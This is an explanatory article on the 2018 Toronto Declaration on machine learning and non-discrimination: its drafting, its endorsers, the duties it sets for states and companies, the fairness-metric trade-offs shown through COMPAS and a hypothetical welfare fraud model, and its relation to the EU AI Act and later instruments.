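# The 2018 Toronto Declaration on Machine Learning and Non-Discrimination

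## How the Declaration was written and who endorsed it

The Toronto Declaration is a statement on how existing human rights law applies to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit software to data instead of writing out its rules. Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, published it in Toronto on 16 May 2018, at the opening of RightsCon, Access Now's annual conference on technology and human rights. The organisers later revised the wording. The current text, *The Toronto Declaration*, has 59 numbered paragraphs, most of them about what states and companies should do to prevent discrimination by machine learning systems and give redress to people the systems harm.

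The Declaration has no legal force of its own, as MobileSyrup's *Toronto coalition calls for machine learning systems to respect human rights* (2018) reported on launch day. In its press release, Access Now (2018) used looser wording and promised a global ethics framework "that is legally binding". That phrase applies to the treaties behind the Declaration, which bind only states.

### Bias, discrimination and whom the law binds

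A machine learning system can pick up bias from its data. If an employer trains a system on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and managers passed over women in those years, the system will tend to do the same, even though nobody wrote a rule about women. Bias can also come from having too little data about a group. A face recognition system trained on few pictures of dark-skinned women will probably make more mistakes with them. Access Now and Amnesty cited a gap of this kind, between white men and women of colour, in their proposal for the Internet Governance Forum session *The Toronto Declaration on machine learning* (2018).

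Bias can also come from the target, the quantity that engineers choose for the system to predict. A police force may want to know where crime will happen, but it has records only of the crime that officers noticed. A system trained on those records sends patrols to districts that already had many. Officers then record more offences there, which seems to confirm the prediction. The Toronto Declaration warns against such loops in paragraph 16, which refers to goals that create "self-fulfilling markers of success".

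Amnesty could cite real cases. In a June 2017 article, Anna Bacciarelli, who worked on technology at Amnesty and became one of the Declaration's lead drafters, described risk scores that judges consulted in Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that the scores were skewed against Black defendants. Bacciarelli (2017) also described a lawsuit in Idaho on behalf of 4,000 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Software using flawed and unrepresentative data had cut their Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, and nobody had told them why. The Idaho complaint is as much about the missing explanation as about unequal treatment, and the Declaration covers remedies as well as prevention.

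Whether a skewed result is discrimination in law depends on the definition. Paragraph 13 of the Declaration repeats the one in *General Comment No. 18 Non-discrimination* (1989), issued by the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant forbids discrimination without defining it, so the committee supplied a definition, drawing on the older convention against racial discrimination. Under this definition, discrimination is a distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference that is based on a ground such as race, sex, religion or "other status" and has "the purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights.

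That definition covers purpose or effect, and the "or" is important for machine learning. If purpose were the only test, a victim would have to show that somebody meant to disadvantage the group, and with a fitted model there is often no such person. Under the effect test, the victim only has to show the outcome. The UN committee on racial discrimination reads the phrase in its own convention the same way in its recommendation in *General Comments and Recommendations*.

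The drafters left out a qualification from later in the same comment, where the UN Human Rights Committee observed that "not every differentiation of treatment will constitute discrimination". Differences are permissible if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate. This qualification matters a great deal for software designed to sort people. The organisers acknowledge on the Toronto Declaration's *Human rights and AI* page that machine learning systems are "designed to discriminate, in some respects". In many disputes, then, the parties will agree that the system treats people differently and argue about whether the difference is justified. Paragraph 13 doesn't include the test for deciding this, so readers have to go back to the comment to find it.

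Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, and paragraph 45 of the Toronto Declaration asks companies to look for both. A lending system discriminates directly if it takes race as an input and marks down Black applicants. Deleting race from the data does little to prevent indirect discrimination. In a segregated city, a system that relies heavily on postcodes may still turn down many of the same applicants, which is indirect discrimination if the lender cannot adequately justify its use of postcodes.

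Human rights treaties such as the Covenant are agreements between states, so they do not bind companies in the same way. For companies, the Toronto Declaration relies on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Companies are expected to meet it through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and disclosing the harm they may do. The Guiding Principles do not make this a legal duty, but a state can do so by legislating. Paragraph 8 of the Declaration follows this distinction, using "obligations" for states and "a responsibility" for companies. Paragraph 10 blurs it by calling human rights law "universally binding".

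### Why Amnesty and Access Now wrote it

Amnesty had the idea for the Declaration at least eleven months before the launch. After attending AI for Good, a summit on the social effects of AI, Bacciarelli wrote that Amnesty wanted to work with technologists and researchers on human rights principles for the field. Her colleague Sherif Elsayed-Ali explained why in August 2018, in OpenGlobalRights' *New human rights principles on artificial intelligence*. He wrote that Amnesty's staff were encouraged by the wide interest in AI ethics, including among businesses, but that human rights standards were largely missing from the discussion and got "usually nothing more than a passing reference". This is a campaigner's impression, as he gave no count of documents. He also saw some places starting to treat AI ethics as a matter of local culture, and disliked this because it could leave people in different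 countries with different levels of protection from the same technology.

On the Toronto Declaration's *Human rights and AI* page, the organisers argue more forcefully against relying on ethics. They say ethical principles are "not universal, measurable or enforceable", while human rights come with legal definitions and ways to hold violators to account. The argument is strongest for states, because most have ratified the main treaties and in many countries a person can take the government to court over discrimination. It is weaker for companies, because the Guiding Principles have no tribunal behind them. On measurability, the Declaration gives no numerical threshold at which a difference between groups becomes unlawful. The organisers also call ethics complementary to human rights on the same page, and the Declaration's notes refer readers to several ethical codes, including the Asilomar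 AI Principles.

The drafters give several reasons for focusing on equality among the rights that machine learning may affect. They regard it as the right that underpins the others, they saw significant evidence of harm to it already, and automated systems can affect a great many people quickly. They also needed to limit the scope of a text with many contributors, and did so by focusing on a single right.

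### The drafting

The Toronto Declaration's *Authors* page lists five people who wrote the original document and ran the process: Bacciarelli and Joe Westby of Amnesty, and Fanny Hidvégi, Estelle Massé and Drew Mitnick of Access Now. A steering committee of seven helped them settle its scope and content. Its members were Elsayed-Ali, William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Boye Adegoke of Paradigm Initiative Nigeria, Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International, Malavika Jayaram of Digital Asia Hub, the researcher Yasodara Córdova, and Solon Barocas of Cornell University, who studies fairness in machine learning. Elsayed-Ali says the drafters interviewed dozens of experts and consulted widely on a draft. The Declaration's *Supporting material* page credits earlier work that they borrowed from, including a proposal for algorithmic impact assessments from the AI Now Institute,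 a research centre at New York University.

On 15 May 2018, the day before RightsCon opened, the organisers gathered a larger group at the Toronto offices of Element AI, a Canadian AI company, to argue over key points and edit sections together. The *Authors* page lists 32 participants for that day, mostly advocates and academics. The list also includes Norberto Andrade, a privacy and public policy manager at Facebook; Philippe Beaudoin, who led research at Element AI; Maroussia Levesque from Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry; and Tim Engelhardt from the UN human rights office. Unlike these four, two participants are listed as observers only, one from UNESCO and one from the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and non-profits together. Barocas, Isaac and Córdova are not among the 32, so they probably made any contributions earlier.

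The day after the meeting, the two organisations published nearly identical press releases that differed on who had attended. Access Now listed experts from civil society, the public sector and academia, while Amnesty International's *Human rights for the age of artificial intelligence* (2018) listed technology companies instead of the public sector. Both groups were present, but the 32 participants included only two company employees and one official of a national government. In their later proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, the organisers called the Declaration a joint product of industry, government, civil society and academia, which overstates the role of the first two.

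### The endorsers

The organisers launched the Declaration at noon on 16 May and invited any "organisation, company or government" to sign it (Access Now, *The Toronto Declaration*, 2018). Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, had already endorsed it. In its statement, *Toronto Declaration* (2018), Human Rights Watch explained, much as Elsayed-Ali did, that the Declaration appealed because it put the law at the centre after plenty of talk about ethics. Its staff added that privacy, free expression and the right to life needed similar work.

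The Center for Human Rights Science at Carnegie Mellon University endorsed the Declaration within a week, for a somewhat different reason. Piracés and Aronson (2018), in *CHRS Endorses the "Toronto Declaration" on Equality and Non-Discrimination*, complained that human rights groups tend to look at AI "through a dystopian lens". They accepted that the dangers are real but also wanted AI to advance rights. They doubted that legislators could bring this about, since laws can limit harm but cannot mandate good outcomes. They welcomed a passage in the preamble on the right to benefit from science, which the drafters tied to better diagnosis and wider access to health care. The launch text gave the duty to promote that right to private actors as well as states, while the revised paragraph 5 gives it only to states. The center planned more work on using machine learning to analyse video and reconstruct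 events in three dimensions. Enrique Piracés had taken part in the drafting day and helped to edit the Declaration.

An April 2024 copy of the Toronto Declaration's endorsement list has 33 entries: 24 under civil society, three university centres and six individuals. The 24 include Amnesty, Access Now and groups from Nigeria, Pakistan and Australia. The list includes no recognised state. The one entry that looks diplomatic, the Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich, is an arts group. Gakhal and Haarich (2019), in *Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich*, say it connects artists with the technology world.

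It is fairly safe to conclude that no technology company had publicly endorsed the Declaration by April 2024, and there is no sign that one has done so since. The archived web page has no names under the heading "Tech sector". Names could have been lost in archiving, for example if they had appeared as logos and the images had dropped out, but other evidence makes that unlikely. A year after the launch, in Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019), an Amnesty campaigner wrote that companies which had helped with the wording "have shied away from publicly endorsing it". In August 2026 the Toronto Declaration home page credited endorsements to civil society and research groups and mentioned no company or government. The same may not be true of companies in general, because the archived page's civil society column includes an organisation called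 Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corporation.

Absence from the list of endorsers is weak evidence that a participant in the drafting day objected to the Declaration. Of the 32 participants, 27 came from outside Amnesty and Access Now. Ten of those 27 have a counterpart on the list, seven through their organisations (Human Rights Watch, Wikimedia, AI Now, GLAAD, WITNESS, Paradigm Initiative and the Carnegie Mellon center) and three as individual signatories. The remaining 17 include everyone from a company, a government or the UN, but also people from Privacy International and Digital Asia Hub, whose staff sat on the steering committee, and from European Digital Rights, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Upturn, all of them advocacy groups. Privacy International is unlikely to have stayed off the list because it objected to applying human rights law to algorithms. Some organisations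 may never have got round to signing, or may have a policy against joint statements. UN offices and ministries have their own reasons for caution, and an official can edit a paragraph without committing a government to it.

The list is good evidence of who was willing to be named in public, but not of whom the organisers asked, who refused, or why. Lack of contact cannot fully explain why companies are missing from it, because about 450 people from the private sector attended that year's RightsCon, 18 per cent of the 2,520 participants, according to Access Now's *Outcomes Report* (2018). Elsayed-Ali had hoped that broad support from civil society would signal to technology companies that they should endorse the Declaration too. Civil society support was modest, and the companies did not endorse it.

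The only account of why companies declined to endorse the Declaration comes from Amnesty International, whose request they had turned down. It is second-hand, and consists of two remarks that an Amnesty campaigner attributed to unnamed company representatives. One said the Declaration "reads like it was written by angry people", and the campaigner cheerfully admitted to the anger. The other remark was that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable", and the campaigner replied that the standards already existed. Both sides could be right about accountability. The Guiding Principles set an expectation for every company, whether or not it signs anything, but signing would have turned that expectation into the company's own public promise, and Amnesty and the other groups on the list regularly quote such promises back to companies.

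## What the Declaration requires of states and companies

A company that endorsed the Toronto Declaration would be promising to look for discrimination in its machine learning systems, to let outsiders audit the risky ones, and sometimes not to deploy a system. The Declaration gives states more duties, mostly in firmer wording. Paragraphs 22 to 41 cover states, 42 to 51 cover companies, and 52 to 56 cover remedies.

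To illustrate these duties, suppose a welfare agency buys a model from a private supplier to choose which claims its fraud investigators examine. The true fraud rate is 2% among both minority claimants and everyone else, and the model flags every fraudulent claim.

| | Minority claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Claimants the model flags | 240 (12%) | 320 (4%) |
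| Fraudulent claimants, all of whom it flags | 40 | 160 |
| Innocent claimants it flags | 200 of 1,960 (10.2%) | 160 of 7,840 (2.0%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16.7% | 50% |

The model doesn't use ethnicity as an input, and nobody meant it to treat minority claimants worse. But an innocent minority claimant is five times as likely as any other innocent claimant to face an investigation.

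### The agency's duties

Under paragraph 31 of the Toronto Declaration, a state "must thoroughly investigate" a system for discrimination before acquiring it, before using it and for as long as it runs. The Declaration lists methods, including impact assessments, trials and live audits, but introduces the list with "may include", which leaves the choice of method open.

If the agency ran the model on last year's claims before signing the contract, it would see the 12% and the 4% immediately. The other figures would take longer, because the agency learns which flags were wrong only after investigators finish, and it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to find out whether the model misses any fraud. Paragraph 31(b) also calls for people from affected groups to join the design, testing and review "as actors with decision-making power". That goes well beyond consultation,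 but the Declaration doesn't explain whether claimants' representatives could block the purchase.

Under paragraph 32, the agency should tell the public that it uses the model, explain in plain terms how the model reaches its results, and publish what it has done about bias. Under paragraph 32(c), it should avoid "black box systems" and never use them in high-risk contexts. The Declaration doesn't define "high-risk", but welfare probably qualifies, because paragraph 27 lists access to benefits among the areas where the danger may be high. The Declaration describes a black box as a system that nobody can hold to meaningful standards of accountability and transparency. A simple formula could therefore be a black box if the supplier kept it secret. A complicated model that auditors can test freely might not count as one, but it would still have to meet paragraph 32's requirement of "explainability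 and intelligibility".

The agency keeps all of these duties when it hires a contractor (paragraph 34). It must keep control of the system and make the supplier carry out human rights due diligence (paragraph 35). It must also train its officials and accept independent oversight, by judges if necessary (paragraph 33). Paragraphs 24 and 40 also call for binding law on private companies' use of machine learning where there is a risk of discrimination.

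Paragraph 29 is the strictest. States "must refrain altogether" from using tools that discriminate or "lead to discriminatory outcomes". Taken literally, this requires the agency to switch the model off once it knows the outcome is discriminatory, however much fraud the model finds.

### The supplier's duties

The supplier should assess the risk of discrimination while developing the model, and should consult affected groups and independent experts (paragraphs 45 and 46). It then has to correct any problems it finds, for example by dropping an input that stands in for ethnicity or by collecting better data. Developers must also submit systems with a significant risk of human rights abuses to independent third-party audits (paragraph 47(c)). If the risk is too high or the supplier cannot mitigate it, the supplier should not deploy the system in that context (paragraph 48).

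The company itself judges whether a risk is "significant" or "too high". The Declaration also doesn't specify who picks the auditor or whether the auditor may publish. Paragraph 49, on monitoring after release, raises a practical problem because the agency holds the claims data and the supplier can't monitor much without it. The contract would have to give the supplier access.

Under paragraph 51, the supplier should disclose how it looked for risks, what it found and what it did in response. The suggested disclosures include "samples of the training data used", which for this model are records of people's benefit claims. Publishing those records unaltered would probably breach the privacy rights that the Declaration defends elsewhere.

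### Remedies for the people flagged

Each of the 200 innocent minority claimants knows only that they received a letter, and can't see how the system treated others. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) notes that someone whose loan application a bank's website rejects likewise can't see whether the site rejects a disproportionate share of women. The claimants therefore have little evidence to take to a lawyer. Redress depends on the agency publishing its figures, and on the supplier setting up a way to tell affected people about the harm and how to challenge it, as paragraph 51(c) suggests.

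Once claimants do know, paragraph 56(c) matters most, because it calls on states to settle which body is legally responsible for a decision. Otherwise the agency can blame the model, and the supplier can say it only supplied a score. Companies should also offer a visible and independent complaints process, subject to appeal and judicial review (paragraph 53). Reparation can include compensation, sanctions and guarantees that the harm will not happen again (paragraph 56(d)). A claimant who lost three months' benefits has an obvious claim to compensation. The claim is weaker for someone who only had to send in some bank statements, and the Declaration gives no guidance on what that person should get.

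### COMPAS and the choice of measure

The Toronto Declaration sets no threshold for discrimination and names no measure of it. The choice of measure hardly matters in the welfare example, because minority claimants do worse on every measure in the table. But it matters a great deal for COMPAS, the Florida court risk score cited in a note to paragraph 56(b), which urges caution about machine learning in the justice system.

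For ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), reporters obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. The scores were based on 137 questions, none of which was about race.

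The developer, Northpointe (later renamed equivant), rejected the charge of racial bias outright in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence rested on predictive parity, which requires that the same share of people rated high risk go on to reoffend in each group. The two sides also argued about data handling, but at least one of the errors was trivial. ProPublica conceded in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that a mistake had affected four of 10,985 defendants.

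Both sides could be right about the numbers, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with one equation:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Combining those figures with ProPublica's error rates gives PPVs of roughly 63% and 59%, which are fairly close.

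The same conflict arises in the welfare example if true fraud among minority claimants is 4% instead of 2%. If the supplier adjusted the model so that it still caught every case and half its flags were correct in each group, it would flag 160 minority claimants, 80 of them innocent. Those 80 are 4.2% of innocent minority claimants, while the model would flag 2.0% of other innocent claimants. To equalise these rates, the supplier would have to clear about 41 of the 80, but then 67% of flags on minority claimants would be correct, against 50% for everyone else. The supplier can therefore equalise either the share of flags that are correct or the share of innocent people flagged, but not both.

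Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores expressed as probabilities. They required a score to mean the same probability in every group, and the average score to be the same in every group, both for people who go on to reoffend and for people who do not. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof applies to human scorers as well as software. The supplier in the original example cannot use it as an excuse, because fraud there is 2% in both groups. But it is little help either, because the fair solution it guarantees for equal base rates is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for finding fraud.

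The base rates may also be unreliable. The Broward figures count people who faced new charges, so if police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the gap between 51% and 39% may come from policing. The equation holds either way, because it takes the recorded outcomes as given.

Unequal error rates can cause harm even when a score has predictive parity. Chouldechova considered a case in which judges give everyone rated high risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of one year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 11 weeks longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

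A literal reading of paragraph 29 is therefore unworkable. If any gap on any measure counted as a discriminatory outcome, states could hardly use a risk score where base rates differ, and the same objection would apply to judges who estimate risk by instinct. The paragraph makes sense only if "discriminatory" means an unjustifiable disparity.

### Justification instead of a threshold

Lawyers read the word that way. The European Court of Human Rights applies much the same test as the UN Human Rights Committee. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how EU law handles claims of indirect discrimination. The claimant first has to show that a rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The burden then moves to the defendant, who must show a legitimate aim and proportionate means. If a less discriminatory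 method would achieve the same aim, the defendant has to use it. So passing or failing a fairness test doesn't determine whether a system is lawful, as *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out in a discussion of hiring software.

American law has a comparable defence. *PopResume* (2026) explains that under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, an employer can justify a disparity by showing that it comes from job-related criteria consistent with business necessity. However, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that the law often treats a decision as discriminatory even when the prediction behind it is true, because the decision-maker should have adjusted its expectations or offered an alternative.

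The welfare agency has a legitimate aim in stopping fraud, but it would struggle to show that its means are necessary, because the extra flags on minority claimants catch no extra fraud. If the model had the same error rate for minority claimants as for others, it would flag about 40 innocent minority claimants instead of 200. A court would want to know whether the supplier could build such a model, which is a much more useful question than whether 12% is too far from 4%.

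Courts still have to decide when a disadvantage is large enough to need justifying, and they use numbers inconsistently. Weerts and colleagues describe *Seymour-Smith*, a case about a rule that employees needed two years' service to claim compensation for dismissal. Some 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, and the EU's Court of Justice thought that this gap of 8.5 points did not, on its face, show a considerably smaller percentage of women. In the welfare example, 96% of other claimants and 88% of minority claimants escape a flag, a gap of 8 points. By that measure the agency seems to have little to explain, but counting innocent people who face investigation gives a ratio of five to one.

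Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, regard this flexibility as deliberate and mostly desirable, since the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm and on the group's history. But they warn that it also lets developers pick whichever measure makes their system look fairest, a practice Meding (2025) discusses as "fairness hacking" in *It's complicated*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a standard statistic as evidence, which judges would still be free to interpret. It compares a group's share of the people who got the bad outcome with its share of those who did not, among people who are alike in other relevant ways. Before any adjustment for those similarities, minority claimants make up 43% of the people flagged and 19% of those not flagged.

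The legal answer adequately explains why the Declaration sets no threshold, but it is less useful to the supplier's engineers, who have to "correct for discrimination" under paragraph 47(a) years before any court looks at the model. The Declaration could have told companies to publish which measure they chose and why. Paragraph 51 nearly does this, since disclosing "the process of identifying risks" should include the choice of measure, but a company could easily read it more narrowly.

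### Measuring bias without data on ethnicity

The agency can discover that its model flags 12% of minority claimants only if it knows who belongs to the minority. Many public bodies don't hold that information, and people from persecuted groups may have good reason to withhold it. ProPublica could test COMPAS for racial bias because the Florida records included race. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that hiding sensitive attributes completely can make discrimination harder to measure and correct. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds friction in EU law between data protection and non-discrimination rules.

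Paragraph 19 of the Declaration accepts that collecting data can help to reduce discrimination, and it asks for extra protection for groups for whom collection is difficult, including protection for sensitive data, but it leaves the problem unsolved. The launch text mentioned only the difficulty and called for protection in general terms.

An agency can check for bias to some extent without knowing each person's ethnicity. It can ask a statistics office for totals by group, which reveal disparities, or it can use a method that needs no demographic data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of the second approach on 298,882 students whom a Dutch agency had scored for misuse of grants. The tool searched for clusters of students whom the algorithm treated differently. Its findings agreed with aggregated statistics on non-European migration background,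 which is encouraging, but the test still relied on those official statistics to confirm the result.

### "Where possible" and the changes since the launch

In paragraph 57 the signatories call on governments and companies to avoid discrimination "where possible". This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 29, which has no exceptions. A sympathetic reader can take the phrase as an admission that testing cannot rule out every bias, especially as the next sentence requires remedies where discrimination arises. But a government lawyer could read it as excusing a failure to prevent discrimination.

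The phrase was not in the corresponding paragraph (54) of Access Now's launch text. Most of the other important changes made the text stricter. A company facing a risk it cannot mitigate "should not deploy" the system, where the launch text had "should consider not deploying". States must now "refrain altogether" from discriminatory tools, rather than just "refrain". The organisers also removed a passage beginning "To the extent discrimination cannot be eliminated" from the section on states. The concession to practicality has therefore moved from the duties to the conclusion, where it weakens the Declaration less.

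The change to the remedies is harder to judge. The launch text called for penalties on bodies that had failed to take appropriate action against discriminatory outcomes. Paragraph 56(d) now puts victims first and makes sanctions one form of reparation, "where appropriate". This is probably better for the 200 claimants, who would receive compensation but not the money from a fine, which goes to the treasury. However, the change may also do less to deter a careless supplier.

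### Legal force

Access Now's press release uses the phrase "legally binding", which applies to the treaties but not to the Declaration's advice on how to comply with them. The Declaration's notes help to distinguish the two. It cites the Human Rights Committee's reading of the Covenant for the ban on discrimination by public authorities (paragraph 28), but for the rule against black boxes (paragraph 32(c)) it cites a report by the AI Now Institute, which cannot make binding rules. If the state has ratified the Covenant, an unjustified disparity in the agency's flags breaches the treaty regardless of the Declaration. Buying a secret model goes against the Declaration but does not, by itself, breach the Covenant's ban on discrimination.

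The supplier's legal position depends on where it operates. Weerts and colleagues explain that the EU's non-discrimination directives bind private companies only through the national laws that implement them. They add that the Court of Justice has let people rely on the non-discrimination article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against private parties, though Meding says the extent to which the Charter applies between private parties is still debated. The directives are also narrower than the Declaration, because for goods and services they protect people only on grounds of sex and of racial or ethnic origin. A lender whose model rejected disabled borrowers without good reason would fall short of the Declaration without breaching those directives, though it might still breach national law.

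Duties such as the outside audit in paragraph 47(c) bind a supplier only if a law or contract includes them. A contract may be quicker, since a public agency could include the audit without waiting for parliament to pass a law. Under paragraph 35, public authorities should also require due diligence from the companies they buy from.

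## What governments and companies did with it

Since 2018 several governments have written duties like these into law. It is hard to tell how much the Declaration influenced them, because its drafters borrowed so much themselves. At the launch, Dinah PoKempner, general counsel of Human Rights Watch, told a RightsCon session that much of the language on equality came from the Covenant. "It's not as though we just invented something," she said, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Machine learning systems that discriminate violate human rights, Toronto-based declaration says*. A ministry that wrote a similar rule five years later could also have drawn on the Covenant. A citation is better evidence of influence than similar wording, since it at least shows that the writer knew of the Declaration.

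### Who cited it

The most important citation of the Declaration comes from E. Tendayi Achiume, who was the UN Special Rapporteur on racism in 2020. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, and states are free to ignore them. In *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, Achiume (2020) told states to ground ethical guidelines for AI in binding law and cited the Declaration as an example of how to do so. She also set out the Declaration's three steps for companies: identify possible discrimination, prevent or mitigate it while tracking the results, and be open about the effort. Her report gives these alongside the steps in the UN Guiding Principles (assess impacts, act on the findings, track the response, communicate). The two lists overlap almost entirely, and the Declaration mostly added the focus on discrimination.

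This citation may have come from a consultation that Achiume's team held with outside groups in December 2019. Access Now (2020) recalled a year later that its submission had cited the Declaration. Achiume may have known of it anyway, because an official from the UN human rights office had attended the drafting day.

Achiume went further than the Declaration on some points. The Declaration leaves impact assessments optional for states, but Achiume wanted every public authority to complete an equality impact assessment before adopting such a system, and thought a mainly voluntary approach would fail. She was also much firmer about data on ethnicity. She urged states to collect statistics broken down by race and ethnic origin, and criticised EU countries that prohibit this, because they then cannot find the discrimination they have a duty to stop.

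Supporters at the launch hoped that the UN might adopt the Declaration itself. Achiume's report seems to be as close as it has come.

National governments seem to have cited the Declaration rarely, if at all. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, calls for human rights due diligence, algorithmic transparency and redress, and warns about discrimination through algorithmic bias. Its footnotes refer to the coalition's earlier statements, a UN resolution and a Council of Europe treaty, but not to the Declaration. It is also softer than the Declaration, saying that governments should require due diligence "where appropriate" and "explore" legal frameworks for remedies.

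In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended a moratorium on "black box" AI in decisions by companies as well as government agencies, as Digital Watch's *Australian Human Rights Commission recommends moratorium on high-risk facial recognition technology* reported. Paragraph 32(c) of the Declaration has a similar rule for states, but the resemblance doesn't show where the commission got the idea. The recommendation has not had much effect. In 2026 the commission was still warning that AI in government decisions lacks appropriate legislative safeguards.

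The organisers have claimed a broader influence. Their website lists later texts on AI and human rights, "many of which borrow from or mention" the Declaration. The list includes the OECD's AI principles and work by the Council of Europe and the UN human rights office, but the organisers don't specify which texts borrowed what. The original version of *Datasheets for Datasets*, which the list credits to Microsoft, cannot have borrowed from the Declaration because it appeared online in March 2018, two months before the launch.

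### Older surveys of AI principles

Two surveys from before the boom in generative AI give some idea of how common the Declaration's approach was early on. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 sets of AI principles from public and private bodies. Human rights were a major focus, especially in documents from civil society and intergovernmental organisations. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the five civil society documents in that collection and found that three explicitly adopted a human rights framework. One of the three was the Declaration and another was a report by Access Now, which helped prepare the Declaration, so the finding is weaker evidence of a wider movement than it seems.

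Prabhakaran and colleagues also went through 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAT*, the main academic conference on fairness in algorithms. They found one research paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights scholarship. Another 12 papers only used the phrase "human rights". This supports Sherif Elsayed-Ali's complaint about passing references, at least among academics. The other research can still be useful for human rights. For example, Chouldechova's equation doesn't draw on human rights scholarship, but nobody can sensibly apply paragraph 29 without it.

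Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that most research on discrimination in machine learning took its idea of discrimination from American law and concentrated on race and gender, while human rights law gives equal standing to religion and language. An engineer who relied on that research could test a system thoroughly without checking how it treats speakers of a minority language.

### The EU's AI Act

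The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and one of its duties closely resembles paragraph 31 of the Declaration. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they deploy most kinds of high-risk system. Lenders that use AI to score borrowers and insurers that use it to price life and health cover must do the same. The welfare agency would have to do an assessment if its fraud model counted as high-risk. A private employer that bought hiring software generally would not, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. The Declaration, by contrast, expects every company to look for discrimination.

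The duty does not apply yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that bought its model in 2026 could therefore run it for about four years before the high-risk rules applied to it.

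Amnesty and Access Now opposed the delay. They were among nine organisations behind the European Digital Rights network's position paper, *The AI Omnibus* (2026). *The AI Omnibus* argued that worries about missing technical standards and guidance called for more help with implementation. It also argued that the delay rewards companies for putting systems on the market early, because systems on sale before the deadline may escape the full rules unless someone substantially modifies them. This second argument is strong. The case for delay also has some merit, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities meant to supervise the rules, though they could have done so sooner.

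The negotiators kept the impact assessment itself, but deployers may refer to parts of an assessment they have already done under data protection law. EDRi fears that some will use this as a shortcut, and many data protection assessments concentrate on security. For the fraud model, such an assessment might confirm that the agency stores claimants' records safely without checking whether the model flags innocent minority claimants more often than others.

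The Act also lets a supplier decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive area such as welfare. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register these decisions publicly. The negotiators kept it after heavy pressure from civil society, but they shortened the public entry. It no longer has to include the supplier's reasons or the countries where the supplier sells the system. Without the reasons, outsiders will find it hard to challenge a supplier's decision.

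One change in the omnibus should help with measuring bias. The law now allows more companies and public bodies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that nobody has to use this permission. EDRi and its partners still dislike it because they expect it to make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. Achiume's recommendation supports the opposite view, and hers is the stronger argument where discrimination is concerned. The privacy risk is real, but it is a reason for strict conditions on the data.

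### The Council of Europe's convention and Canada's directive

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states, according to the website of the Council's Secretary General, Alain Berset. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three member-state ratifications are still needed.

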